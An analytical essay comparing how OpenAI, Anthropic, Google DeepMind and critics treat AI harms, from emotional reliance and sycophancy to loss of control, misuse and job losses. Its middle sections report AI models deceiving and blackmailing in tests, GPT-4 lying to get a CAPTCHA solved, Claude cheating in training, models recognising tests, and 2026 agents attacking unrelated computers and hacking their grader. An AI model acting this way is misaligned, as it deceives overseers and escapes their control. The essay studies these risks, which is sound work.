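The trial doesn't prove that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants largely chose how long to talk, and no group went without a chatbot. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* leaves open the possibility that lonely people simply talk more. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* adds that those who felt more alone after heavy use had mostly felt fairly alone beforehand. Even if loneliness comes first, an assistant's heaviest users include many of the people most likely to become dependent on it, which is a good reason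 to design for them.

A companion study covered almost 40 million interactions with ChatGPT and a survey of more than 4,000 users. It found that only a small number of people relied on ChatGPT for emotional support, but they were among its heaviest users.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of serious distress or attachment. The 0.15% estimated to express suicidal thoughts would be about 1.2 million people. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) and City AM's *ChatGPT* report the estimates. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the share of test responses that met OpenAI's standards before and after an update to its GPT-5 model.

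| Sign in users' conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The first three columns count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. The scores come from automated tests against OpenAI's own definition of a good response. That definition is not arbitrary, since OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the update. But outsiders would have to repeat the tests to know how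 much safer users are.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published that August, reported "meaningful improvements" in how GPT-5 avoided unhealthy emotional reliance. Two months later, OpenAI reported that the same model had met the company's standard in only half of the tests on emotional reliance. Both statements can be true if the model before GPT-5 did worse, but a reader in August would probably not have guessed how often GPT-5 fell short.

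For its June 2025 study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% of them as emotional, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Someone who talks to an assistant for hours every day could be a tiny share of either total.

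In Anthropic's study of supportive conversations, Claude resisted what users wanted in fewer than 10% of conversations, mostly for safety reasons, and people tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic acknowledged that this did not show any lasting benefit, and wondered whether endless empathy with little pushback might change what people expect from one another. Answering that would require following the same people for months, whereas the study looked only at single conversations.

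### A model that agreed too much

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to say what its user wants to hear. Anthropic researchers measured it in 2022, and Gabriel and colleagues cite that work.

The 2024 study's warning about assistants trained to please people came true for ChatGPT a year later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and people quickly noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

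Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had been a year earlier. The 2024 study had anticipated this use and warned that measures of what users like could hide the harm.

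OpenAI deserves credit for explaining in detail what went wrong. The episode is better evidence about causes than the trial with MIT, because the company changed the training and the behaviour changed with it. It provides less evidence about how many people were harmed in those few days.

The study had also warned about the effects of taking a companion away. When Replika's developer made its chatbots less affectionate in 2023, some users compared the change to losing a loved one. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. The company brought the old model back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The decision was difficult for OpenAI because the warmth that people missed was close to the quality it had been trying to reduce. The study recommends involving users in such changes and explaining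 the reasons, but this only reduces the problem, and it is much easier to avoid creating the attachment.

### Lawsuits and long conversations

Gabriel and colleagues describe a man who ended his life in early 2023, apparently after long exchanges with a chatbot about his fears for the environment. They also warn, in a single sentence, that assistants might reinforce vulnerable users' distorted beliefs, which is roughly what people later called AI psychosis.

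In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more suits followed that November, four over suicides and three from people who said ChatGPT had led them into delusions or a breakdown.

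Google has faced similar claims. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots whose founders Google had rehired, agreed to settle suits from several families. Neither a complaint nor a settlement establishes what caused a death.

Soon after the Raine suit, OpenAI said it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also reports plans for stronger protections for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts. These measures resemble the study's recommendations, which include age checks, reminders to take a break, and a way to reach human professionals from the assistant.

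In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an assistant's safeguards could weaken as a conversation gets longer. None of the eight documents seems to have warned of this. Gabriel and colleagues write that people can become attached to an assistant they use for a long time, but assume that the assistant's behaviour stays about the same. If it doesn't, an assistant can pass every short test and then fail the people who talk to it most, who are also the most likely to depend on it.

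The documents also leave open how to protect people in crisis without intruding on everyone else. The 2024 study recommends monitoring conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and elsewhere recommends that companies respect the setting in which people share information, but it doesn't explain how to do both. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. If the company then alerted a relative or had an employee read the conversation, it would intrude on about seven people who were not at risk for each one who was.

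## Loss of control, weapons and the seizure of power

Most of the dangers in the essays from OpenAI and Anthropic would harm far more people than an assistant that flatters a lonely user. They include an AI system that nobody can stop, an engineered plague, and a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. These large-scale dangers fill the first three of the five categories in Amodei's January 2026 essay. Gabriel and colleagues give them two of twenty chapters, about 25 pages, and spend much of that space on smaller accidents and crimes.

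### Skilled assistants with the wrong goal

The study's chapter on safety is mainly about accidents, in which an AI system does something its designers did not intend. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish two causes. In a capability failure, the assistant isn't good enough at something. For instance, it might treat all users alike because it can't work out what each one needs. In a goal-related failure, the assistant is very capable but pursues the wrong goal, so being more capable makes things worse.

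An AI system can learn the wrong goal through specification gaming, which happens when the feedback in training doesn't capture what the designers want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an example in 2016, before they helped found Anthropic. A system playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race.

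Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Researchers trained a system on a platform game where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the right.

Gabriel and colleagues also explain how such a failure might become a catastrophe. Suppose an assistant compares many plans and picks the one that scores best on some measure. If the measure differs a lot from what people want, and the score keeps rising with more money, energy or power, the highest-scoring plans will tend to include acquiring those things and preventing anyone from switching the assistant off. Some writers think a sufficiently capable system would kill everyone to make sure it couldn't be switched off. Gabriel and colleagues report that there is no scientific consensus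 about this risk, and they give no estimate of their own.

They treat deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that nobody changes its goal, as something to prepare for. In 2024 they wrote that it had not yet appeared, because models could not yet deceive the people overseeing them. Three pages later, they describe a test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The two passages come close to contradicting each other, but they don't, because the worker was not overseeing the model's training.

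### More about hackers than weapons

The chapter on malicious uses covers personalised phishing emails, the discovery of software flaws, fraud, fake images and government surveillance. It also covers attacks on assistants, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an assistant will read. The authors recommend that developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, review possible harms before release, and monitor for misuse afterwards. They also want governments and AI companies to rehearse their response to a crisis.

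Weapons appear only in passing, for example in a remark about chemistry assistants. Neither chapter analyses how AI could help someone start a pandemic, or how a government or company could use it to take over a country. The authors say their list of misuses is not exhaustive and that they concentrate on technology that existed or was close to existing.

They come closest to discussing the seizure of power in a short passage about delegation. People who let an assistant make their decisions also give some power to its "actual controller", who could nudge them in a harmful direction. If a few assistants guided large numbers of people, this controller could influence all of those people, perhaps without breaking any law. The passage mentions only malicious actors, although the most obvious controller is the company that runs the assistant.

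### Acting "as if these risks are existential"

OpenAI's 2023 essay covers the worst outcomes in a few sentences. OpenAI wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do "grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. It also promised to act as if the risks are existential, a precaution that makes sense even if those who doubt the risks turn out to be right.

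But it is hard to tell from the essay what OpenAI expected to give up to guard against existential risk. Its charter had a clause about helping other developers with safety instead of racing them in the final stage. Independent review before training a new system would be an obvious precaution, but OpenAI said only that it might become important "at some point".

The two dangers that OpenAI names also call for different responses. The risk of a misaligned system is a reason to go slowly, while the risk of an autocratic regime developing advanced AI first is a reason to hurry. OpenAI did not discuss this conflict in 2023. Amodei does in 2026, and most of his disagreements with his critics stem from it.

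### Why unpredictability worries Amodei

In January 2026, Amodei rejected two opposite views about whether a powerful AI system would turn against people. According to the first, it would not, because developers train it to do what people ask and because, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no source for an impulse to murder people. Amodei replied that AI companies have already seen models deceive, scheme and blackmail in tests, although nobody trained them to do so.

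The second view is the pessimists' claim that training will inevitably produce a system that seeks power. Amodei distrusts the theory in general and objects specifically to an assumption he finds in it, that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these "personas" instead of giving the model a completely new goal.

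He accepts a weaker argument that needs no particular story about power:

1. Training produces strange behaviour that nobody wanted, for many different reasons.
2. Some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to do longer tasks.
3. Some of it will also be destructive.
4. In a sufficiently capable model, such behaviour could threaten humanity.

For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve extinction because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it has to defeat everyone else.

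One of Anthropic's experiments shows why he distrusts neat theories, since few people would have predicted either the problem or its solution from first principles. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the tasks.

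The weaker argument is a convincing reason to worry, but it doesn't establish how much to worry. Amodei calls misalignment a risk with "a measurable probability of happening" but doesn't give a figure. Tests before release may not provide one either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it mistook a test for real use.

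Anthropic's measures include training Claude on its constitution, studying what happens inside its models, monitoring them in use and publishing the problems it finds. On the scale of acknowledgement, Anthropic both analyses these risks and responds to them.

### A virologist for everyone

In his second category, Amodei assumes that the first problem has been solved and AI systems do what people tell them. This creates a new problem, because the systems would also obey people who want to kill.

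He argues that few people have had both the wish and the ability to kill on a vast scale. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill and patience. An assistant that could guide the loner through each step would remove this protection. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

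A hypothetical example shows why he worries about the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Suppose ten people a decade try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1 per decade. Tripling the chance of success raises it to 0.3. If ten times as many people also try, because they no longer need years of training, it rises to 3.

Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used an additional system, called a classifier, to detect and block dangerous answers about biological weapons. For some models, the classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei credits some competitors with using classifiers too, but fears that companies will be tempted to remove them to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them.

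He gives cyberattacks much less space because they are less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Some months later, however, cyberattacks by AI agents helped convince him that the industry had to slow down.

Reducing the risk of losing control of AI may increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse because it would also serve dangerous people. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of misuse. A company's progress on alignment may therefore not make the world safer overall unless the company also limits what people can do with the aligned system.

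### Who might seize power

Amodei thinks that people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other large organisations misusing AI than about loners and terrorists. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Autonomous drones would not refuse. AI could also read everyone's messages to find dissenters, produce propaganda for each person individually, and advise a ruler on strategy. He ranks the groups he worries about, starting with the most dangerous:

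1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI, because so few people are needed to operate these tools that a government could get around the usual safeguards.
3. Undemocratic countries with large data centres, which could seize the computers and the models running on them.
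4. AI companies.

Amodei includes AI companies among those that might seize power because they control data centres and the best models, know the most about using them, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. He says they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

That is a good reason to put companies last today, but it may not remain one. A company would probably be the first to have Amodei's "country of geniuses", and could use it to obtain much of what it lacked. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware privately or use their products for propaganda, but he doesn't make these promises for Anthropic in the essay, which leaves the danger from companies unanswered.

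His main remedies are to deny China advanced chips and to give democracies the AI they need to defend themselves. The second remedy strengthens democracies, which are themselves second on his list. He compares them to an immune system, which people need but which can turn against the body. To limit this danger, he would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home and treat fully autonomous weapons with great caution.

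### What Google DeepMind said elsewhere

Google DeepMind's 2024 study contains little about catastrophe, but a year later the company published a long technical paper on the subject, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. Two of their co-authors, Zachary Kenton and Victoria Krakovna, had also worked on the 2024 study's safety chapter.

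For most risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them, much as OpenAI does. But they think this is not enough for "severe harm", which they define as harm consequential enough to significantly damage humanity. Developers have to prevent such harm before there is clear evidence of the risk, just as Manhattan Project scientists had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

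| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Attacking critical infrastructure | Covered |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong | Covered |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | Overloading a power line that needs repair | Set aside, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
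| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | People gradually lose influence to AI | Set aside, because each risk needs its own approach, often including new institutions |

Shah and colleagues also leave superintelligence for later, along with the possibility that a model's goals drift as it learns during use. They divide loss of control among other categories of risk. If an AI system actively escapes control, they count it as misuse if somebody wanted that to happen and as misalignment if nobody did. If people slowly hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back, it counts as a structural risk, which the paper doesn't address.

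The definitions leave another gap, because misuse and misalignment both involve harm that the developer didn't intend. If a company's leaders told a model to help them take over a country and it obeyed, that would be neither. It might not be a structural risk either, since somebody would clearly be at fault. The authors acknowledge that their four areas don't cover everything. But under the 2024 study's account of alignment, this case would count as a failure, because the developer gains at society's expense.

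The paper is more practical than the study. Google tests its models for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework and adds protections if it finds them. To guard against misalignment, it plans first to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge its work, and then to treat it like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. Many of these methods are still research proposals.

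The authors also believe that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks if developers take appropriate precautions, a judgement the study avoided. They note that never building AGI would prevent the harms but also give up the benefits. Google DeepMind has therefore taken a position on whether to build AGI, and its position is close to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Can the risk become very small?

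In November 2026, Amodei wrote that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would probably take an agreement with China. He does not believe that researchers, even with help from AI systems, are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

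Amodei never says that such an agreement is unnecessary. Lifland infers this from how little the November essay says about one, but coordination with authoritarian governments was the third step of the September plan. In that plan, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk. This is a more modest claim than saying the risk would be very small, since cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would be a great reduction, but few people would call 5% very small. Lifland's agreement is meant to allow time to reduce the remaining risk.

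The dispute partly goes back to the January essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found much of the essay good but thought it caricatured people who were more worried than Amodei. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had answered the point about a single narrow goal. He argued that writers use an AI whose only goal is paperclips to keep the explanation simple, but that an AI with goals for paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would behave in much the same way, because power helps with all of them.

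This reply addresses the number of goals but not Amodei's observation that current models don't pursue any goal very consistently. Mowshowitz expects this inconsistency to disappear as AI systems become more capable, while Amodei expects at least some of the complexity to last. Neither can cite a system capable enough to show which of them is right.

Mowshowitz also objects to the phrase "autonomy risks" because it lets readers avoid the thought that everyone might die. Harlan Stewart, another critic he quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company should have to show that its project will not destroy the world, rather than ask critics to prove that it will.

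Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he believes that authoritarian states would carry on, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. In January he added that AI's value, trillions of dollars a year, had made it hard to pass even simple safety measures, and that its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. Karpf replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

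The first reason applies mainly to a pause by democracies alone. If China joined a pause and others could check that it had stopped, Amodei would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that developers can build it safely. His critics dispute that belief. He doubts that anyone could enforce such an agreement, but he thinks countries might agree on measures against biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want bioterrorism. Dictators presumably don't want to lose control of their AI systems either, but a country gains a great deal from AI as long as it stays in control, so it would be more tempted to cheat on a pause.

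### The case that the danger is overstated

Amodei attributes the argument about the vacuum cleaner to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. LeCun has long argued that the wish to dominate others comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. On this view, the frightening experiments show little, because researchers put a model into a story in which blackmail is the obvious next move and then treat the blackmail as surprising. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar unnoticed traps, and that Claude's cheating occurred in real training environments. This is a fair answer to the claim that such behavior can't happen, but it doesn't show how often the behavior would happen outside a test.

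Other sceptics accept that some danger exists but think it gets too much attention. In a 2023 essay, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Gabriel and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, reply that policymakers can attend to both problems and that some research helps with both. That is true in principle, but Amodei's essays lend the sceptics some support, because he writes thousands of words about catastrophe and only a few sentences about people who become dependent on an assistant.

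Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology, more like electricity than a new species. They stress that an AI system's capability is different from its power, which people have to grant. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they can monitor and audit an AI system and limit what it may access. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would probably fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies for safety would concentrate power.

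Shah and colleagues, who take severe risks seriously, agree with parts of this. They expect AI to improve without large, sudden jumps, which should give researchers time to anticipate many dangers. They also warn that premature rules can reduce the benefits without reducing the harm. But they think it plausible that AI research will accelerate itself so much that people have very little time to react.

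Sceptics have raised more specific doubts about biological weapons. In 2023 they said that models only offered what people could already find on Google, and later that models could explain the theory but not help anyone through the whole process. Amodei thinks both objections are out of date because models have improved. He takes more seriously an objection he has rarely heard, that the people who would benefit most from such help may not want it. Making a biological weapon takes months, the attacker may well become infected, and it is hard to choose the victims. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. Still, he points out that it would only have to happen once, and that terrorists have sometimes been very patient.

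### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until 2026 both sides argued mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. That September, OpenAI began publishing reports about its own systems under a new disclosure framework. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes the first six as cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

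Four more reports followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that an AI system will do only what people ask. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, without being told to. This happened during OpenAI's own work, not in a scenario that researchers had written to provoke such behavior.

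They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will inevitably try to take over. The agents in that incident also tried to hack the program that was grading them, which looks like a far more skilled version of the boat that went round in circles collecting points. A pessimist could reply that the theory of power-seeking predicts that agents will break into other people's computers to get a better score. Both descriptions fit the incident, and Amodei's argument from unpredictability fits at least as well, since it doesn't depend on why the agents did it.

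The reports also do not show how common such behaviour is. Ten cases in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than ten in a billion, and OpenAI could report only the cases it had found. A rise in reports might mean that the agents were behaving worse or that the company was looking harder.

The Hugging Face incident did little damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if problems appear in minor forms first. But small failures are useful warnings only if somebody notices them in time. OpenAI rated two of the four October cases "critical", and Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

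## Jobs, wealth, information and the environment

An assistant that does exactly what its users ask can still do harm on a large scale by putting people out of work, filling the internet with mediocre text, or using a lot of electricity. Gabriel and colleagues give five chapters and fifty pages to effects like these. In January 2026, Amodei wrote at length about jobs and wealth but much less about the other effects. That June, OpenAI's policy agenda and its plan by Altman and Pachocki covered very different ground.

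| Issue | Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Amodei, January 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | OpenAI, policy agenda, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Analysed | Answered | Absent | Answered |
| Inequality | Analysed | Answered | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Access to AI | Analysed | Mentioned, as regions left behind | Answered, as a goal | Answered |
| Misinformation | Analysed | Analysed, as state propaganda | Absent | Answered |
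| Assistants dealing with one another | Analysed | Mentioned, as an ability | Absent | Absent |
| Energy and water | Analysed | Set aside as minor (water) | Absent | Answered |

The scale gives the policy agenda a generous rating. On jobs, for example, OpenAI works with trade unions on training and publishes data on how people use its tools at work. These are real measures, but small if millions of people lose their jobs.

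### People without an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues use a dinner booking to show that the assistant that commits itself fastest may serve its user best, to someone else's disadvantage. Rita likes Japanese food and Robert likes Italian, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant for their dinner together. If Rita's assistant books a sushi bar a split second before Robert's can reply and then refuses to change the booking, Rita gets her way. Robert may trust Rita less afterwards, without either of them realising that the assistant was to blame. This hardly matters over dinner, but it would if they were politicians dividing public money between schools and social care.

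Assistants could also trigger harmful reactions in one another. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost a trillion dollars in value in fifteen minutes, and many experts blame trading programs that reacted to each other's sales. The fall ended when an automatic circuit breaker paused the market. Gabriel and colleagues want researchers to build similar circuit breakers for assistants, and they suggest that regulators may need the power to make a developer withdraw a release. In the cases that worry them, assistants from several companies may each behave properly, unlike the swarm that alarmed Amodei in September 2026, which consisted of one company's agents behaving badly.

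People who have no assistant may lose out too. If assistants make it easy for their users to arrange meetings with one another, those users may start to see less of everyone else. The chapter on access describes three different ways in which people can be worse off:

- Some people have no assistant, perhaps because they can't pay for one. They might spend longer getting a government benefit, or write a worse college application.
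- Others have a worse assistant. Some speakers of African-American Vernacular English change how they talk so that voice assistants will understand them, which also hides the problem from the developers.
- Some people have only an assistant that harms them or others. If a police assistant were bad at telling Black faces apart, the person wrongly arrested would probably never have used it.

People may also have no real choice but to use an assistant. Migrants at the US border who didn't use an official app faced a higher bar for claiming asylum, and a hospital could one day take appointments only through assistants. The authors recommend that developers design first for the people with the most to lose, instead of adapting a finished product for them later.

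OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT and reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 a year than over it. Free access helps people who would otherwise have no assistant, but it does less to address unequal quality, since Gabriel and colleagues count a limited free version as inferior access. It may even make opting out harder, because organisations can more easily require an assistant once nearly everybody has one. Altman and Pachocki don't discuss people who would rather not have a personal AGI.

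### What an assistant tells its user

The study's chapter on misinformation describes four risks. People may believe what an assistant says because they trust it, and an assistant may tell them what fits their political views. Large amounts of plausible but low-quality text could make reliable information harder to find, and propagandists could use assistants to persuade people one at a time. In one test that Gabriel and colleagues cite, researchers got language models to write persuasive misinformation in 78 out of 100 cases.

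The authors acknowledge that some scholars think others have exaggerated how common misinformation is on social media, and that research hasn't settled how much it shapes political beliefs. Fake content can do harm even when nobody believes it, because a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake.

OpenAI concentrates on deepfakes. It supports laws that would require AI tools to mark the audio and video they generate, and it works with election authorities to give voters accurate information. Amodei worries mainly about governments using AI for propaganda. Both concerns are sensible, but labeling videos doesn't stop an assistant from privately telling users what they want to hear. That can happen without forgery or any intent to harm, and other people never see the conversation.

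Labelling AI-written text is also much easier than recognising it without a label. The study reports that an OpenAI detection tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, the tool would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, so about three out of four accused students would be innocent.

### Four reasons to expect a worse shock

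In 2024 there was little sign that AI was reducing the total number of jobs. Gabriel and colleagues cited a study of almost 100 finance and manufacturing organisations that had adopted AI, in which almost 80% reported no change in the number of jobs. They were also not very worried about programmers. Even if AI came to write 80% or 90% of new code, which they called "another big if", they expected continued demand for software in general and for people who could check the code.

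In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some economists replied that he had committed the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. In January 2026, he wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

Amodei agrees that this is a fallacy and uses farming to explain why. At first machines did only part of the work. Once they did 90% of it, a farmer could spend all day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much, so wages rose. When machines could do nearly everything, people moved to factories and later to offices. He gives four reasons to bet against the same thing happening with AI:

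- AI improves too fast for people to adjust. In about two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers.
- It covers most kinds of mental work at once. Someone who can't get a first job in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI may be taking over the junior work in all three.
- It tends to move up the ladder of ability, from mediocre work to very good work. It may therefore displace people of lower intellectual ability in every profession, and retraining won't help them much.
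- Developers quickly fill the gaps. They measure what a model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them, so the 10% left for people keeps shrinking.

The last reason weakens the comparison with farming the most, because the farmer's wages rose only as long as there was something the machines couldn't do. The breadth of AI matters nearly as much, since AI could also do many of the new jobs that people would otherwise move into.

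Studies differ on which workers gain most from AI assistants. When a company gave one to more than 5,000 customer service agents, they resolved 14% more issues an hour on average, and Gabriel and colleagues report that novices gained the most. In a study of telesales staff, however, the best workers gained the most. An employer whose novices are now nearly as good as its experts could pay the novices more or hire fewer people.

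Amodei also answers several objections. He accepts that some businesses will adopt AI slowly, but his range of up to five years allows for this. Physical jobs may be safe until AI speeds up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but notes that many people already find it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with a therapist.

Economists might also cite comparative advantage, the principle that even if AI is better than people at everything, it can make sense to leave people the tasks where its lead is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, just dealing with a person could cost more than the person's work is worth. This is a fair reply if computing power is plentiful. If computing power stays scarce, using it for small jobs means giving up more valuable ones, so there is still a reason to hire people.

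### A prize of $3 trillion

In a footnote, Amodei estimates what AI might earn. He puts the total value of labour at $60 trillion a year, which must be a world figure, since it is about twice the GDP of the United States. He then imagines a company that supplies labour for 20% of what people cost and has a 25% share of the market:

$60 trillion × 25% × 20% = $3 trillion a year

He uses the calculation to show that revenue on this scale is plausible, but it also shows how much workers could lose. People now earn $15 trillion for the work in a quarter of the market. The company's customers would pay $3 trillion for that work, saving $12 trillion. Workers would lose up to $15 trillion in wages, or five dollars for every dollar of the company's revenue.

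The actual loss could be smaller, because some displaced workers would find other jobs and some customers would buy AI labour for tasks they would never have paid a person to do. Amodei expects the lower price to increase demand. The loss could be larger if rival AI companies, rather than human workers, held the other three quarters of the market. Where AI replaces people, the same work counts as revenue for the company and as a loss for the workers. If the company doubled its market share at the same price, both figures would double.

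Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and some of the businesses that use their products together earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP. That share would have been $600 billion in January 2026, when Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei fears that ordinary people will lose their influence over governments once the economy no longer depends on their work.

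### Who would share the gains

Amodei suggests five remedies. Governments and companies need better data on which jobs AI is displacing, and Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude. AI companies can encourage their customers to do more with their existing staff rather than cut jobs. Employers can move people to other jobs and, in a very rich world, might keep paying them long after their work stops being useful. Wealthy people should give more away, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their wealth. Governments should tax the gains progressively, perhaps with a special tax on AI companies.

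He says all of this only buys time. The tax is the only remedy that comes close to the size of the problem, but he gives no rate and doesn't say which countries would receive the money. This matters because the companies are mostly American and the workers live in many countries. He acknowledges that AI companies can steer their customers only so far, since any competitive company will have to help some customers cut costs.

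Altman and Pachocki promise widely shared gains without mentioning job losses or taxes. Their most definite offer is the personal AGI. But if an employer can buy someone's work from an AI system for a fifth of their salary, owning an assistant doesn't replace that salary, especially when everybody else has one too. OpenAI's policy agenda is more realistic. It raises the possibility of tax reform, stronger safety nets and public wealth funds, which could pay citizens a share of the profits. Governments would have to carry these out, and OpenAI doesn't say how much it would contribute.

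In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 that estimate how unequal the gains might be. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the GDP figures, and *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives workers' share of income. Multiplying GDP by that share shows roughly how much workers would receive, and the rest would go to owners of capital.

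| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Workers' share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, with today's shares | $33.6 trillion | 60% | $20.1 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $16.0 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.4 trillion |

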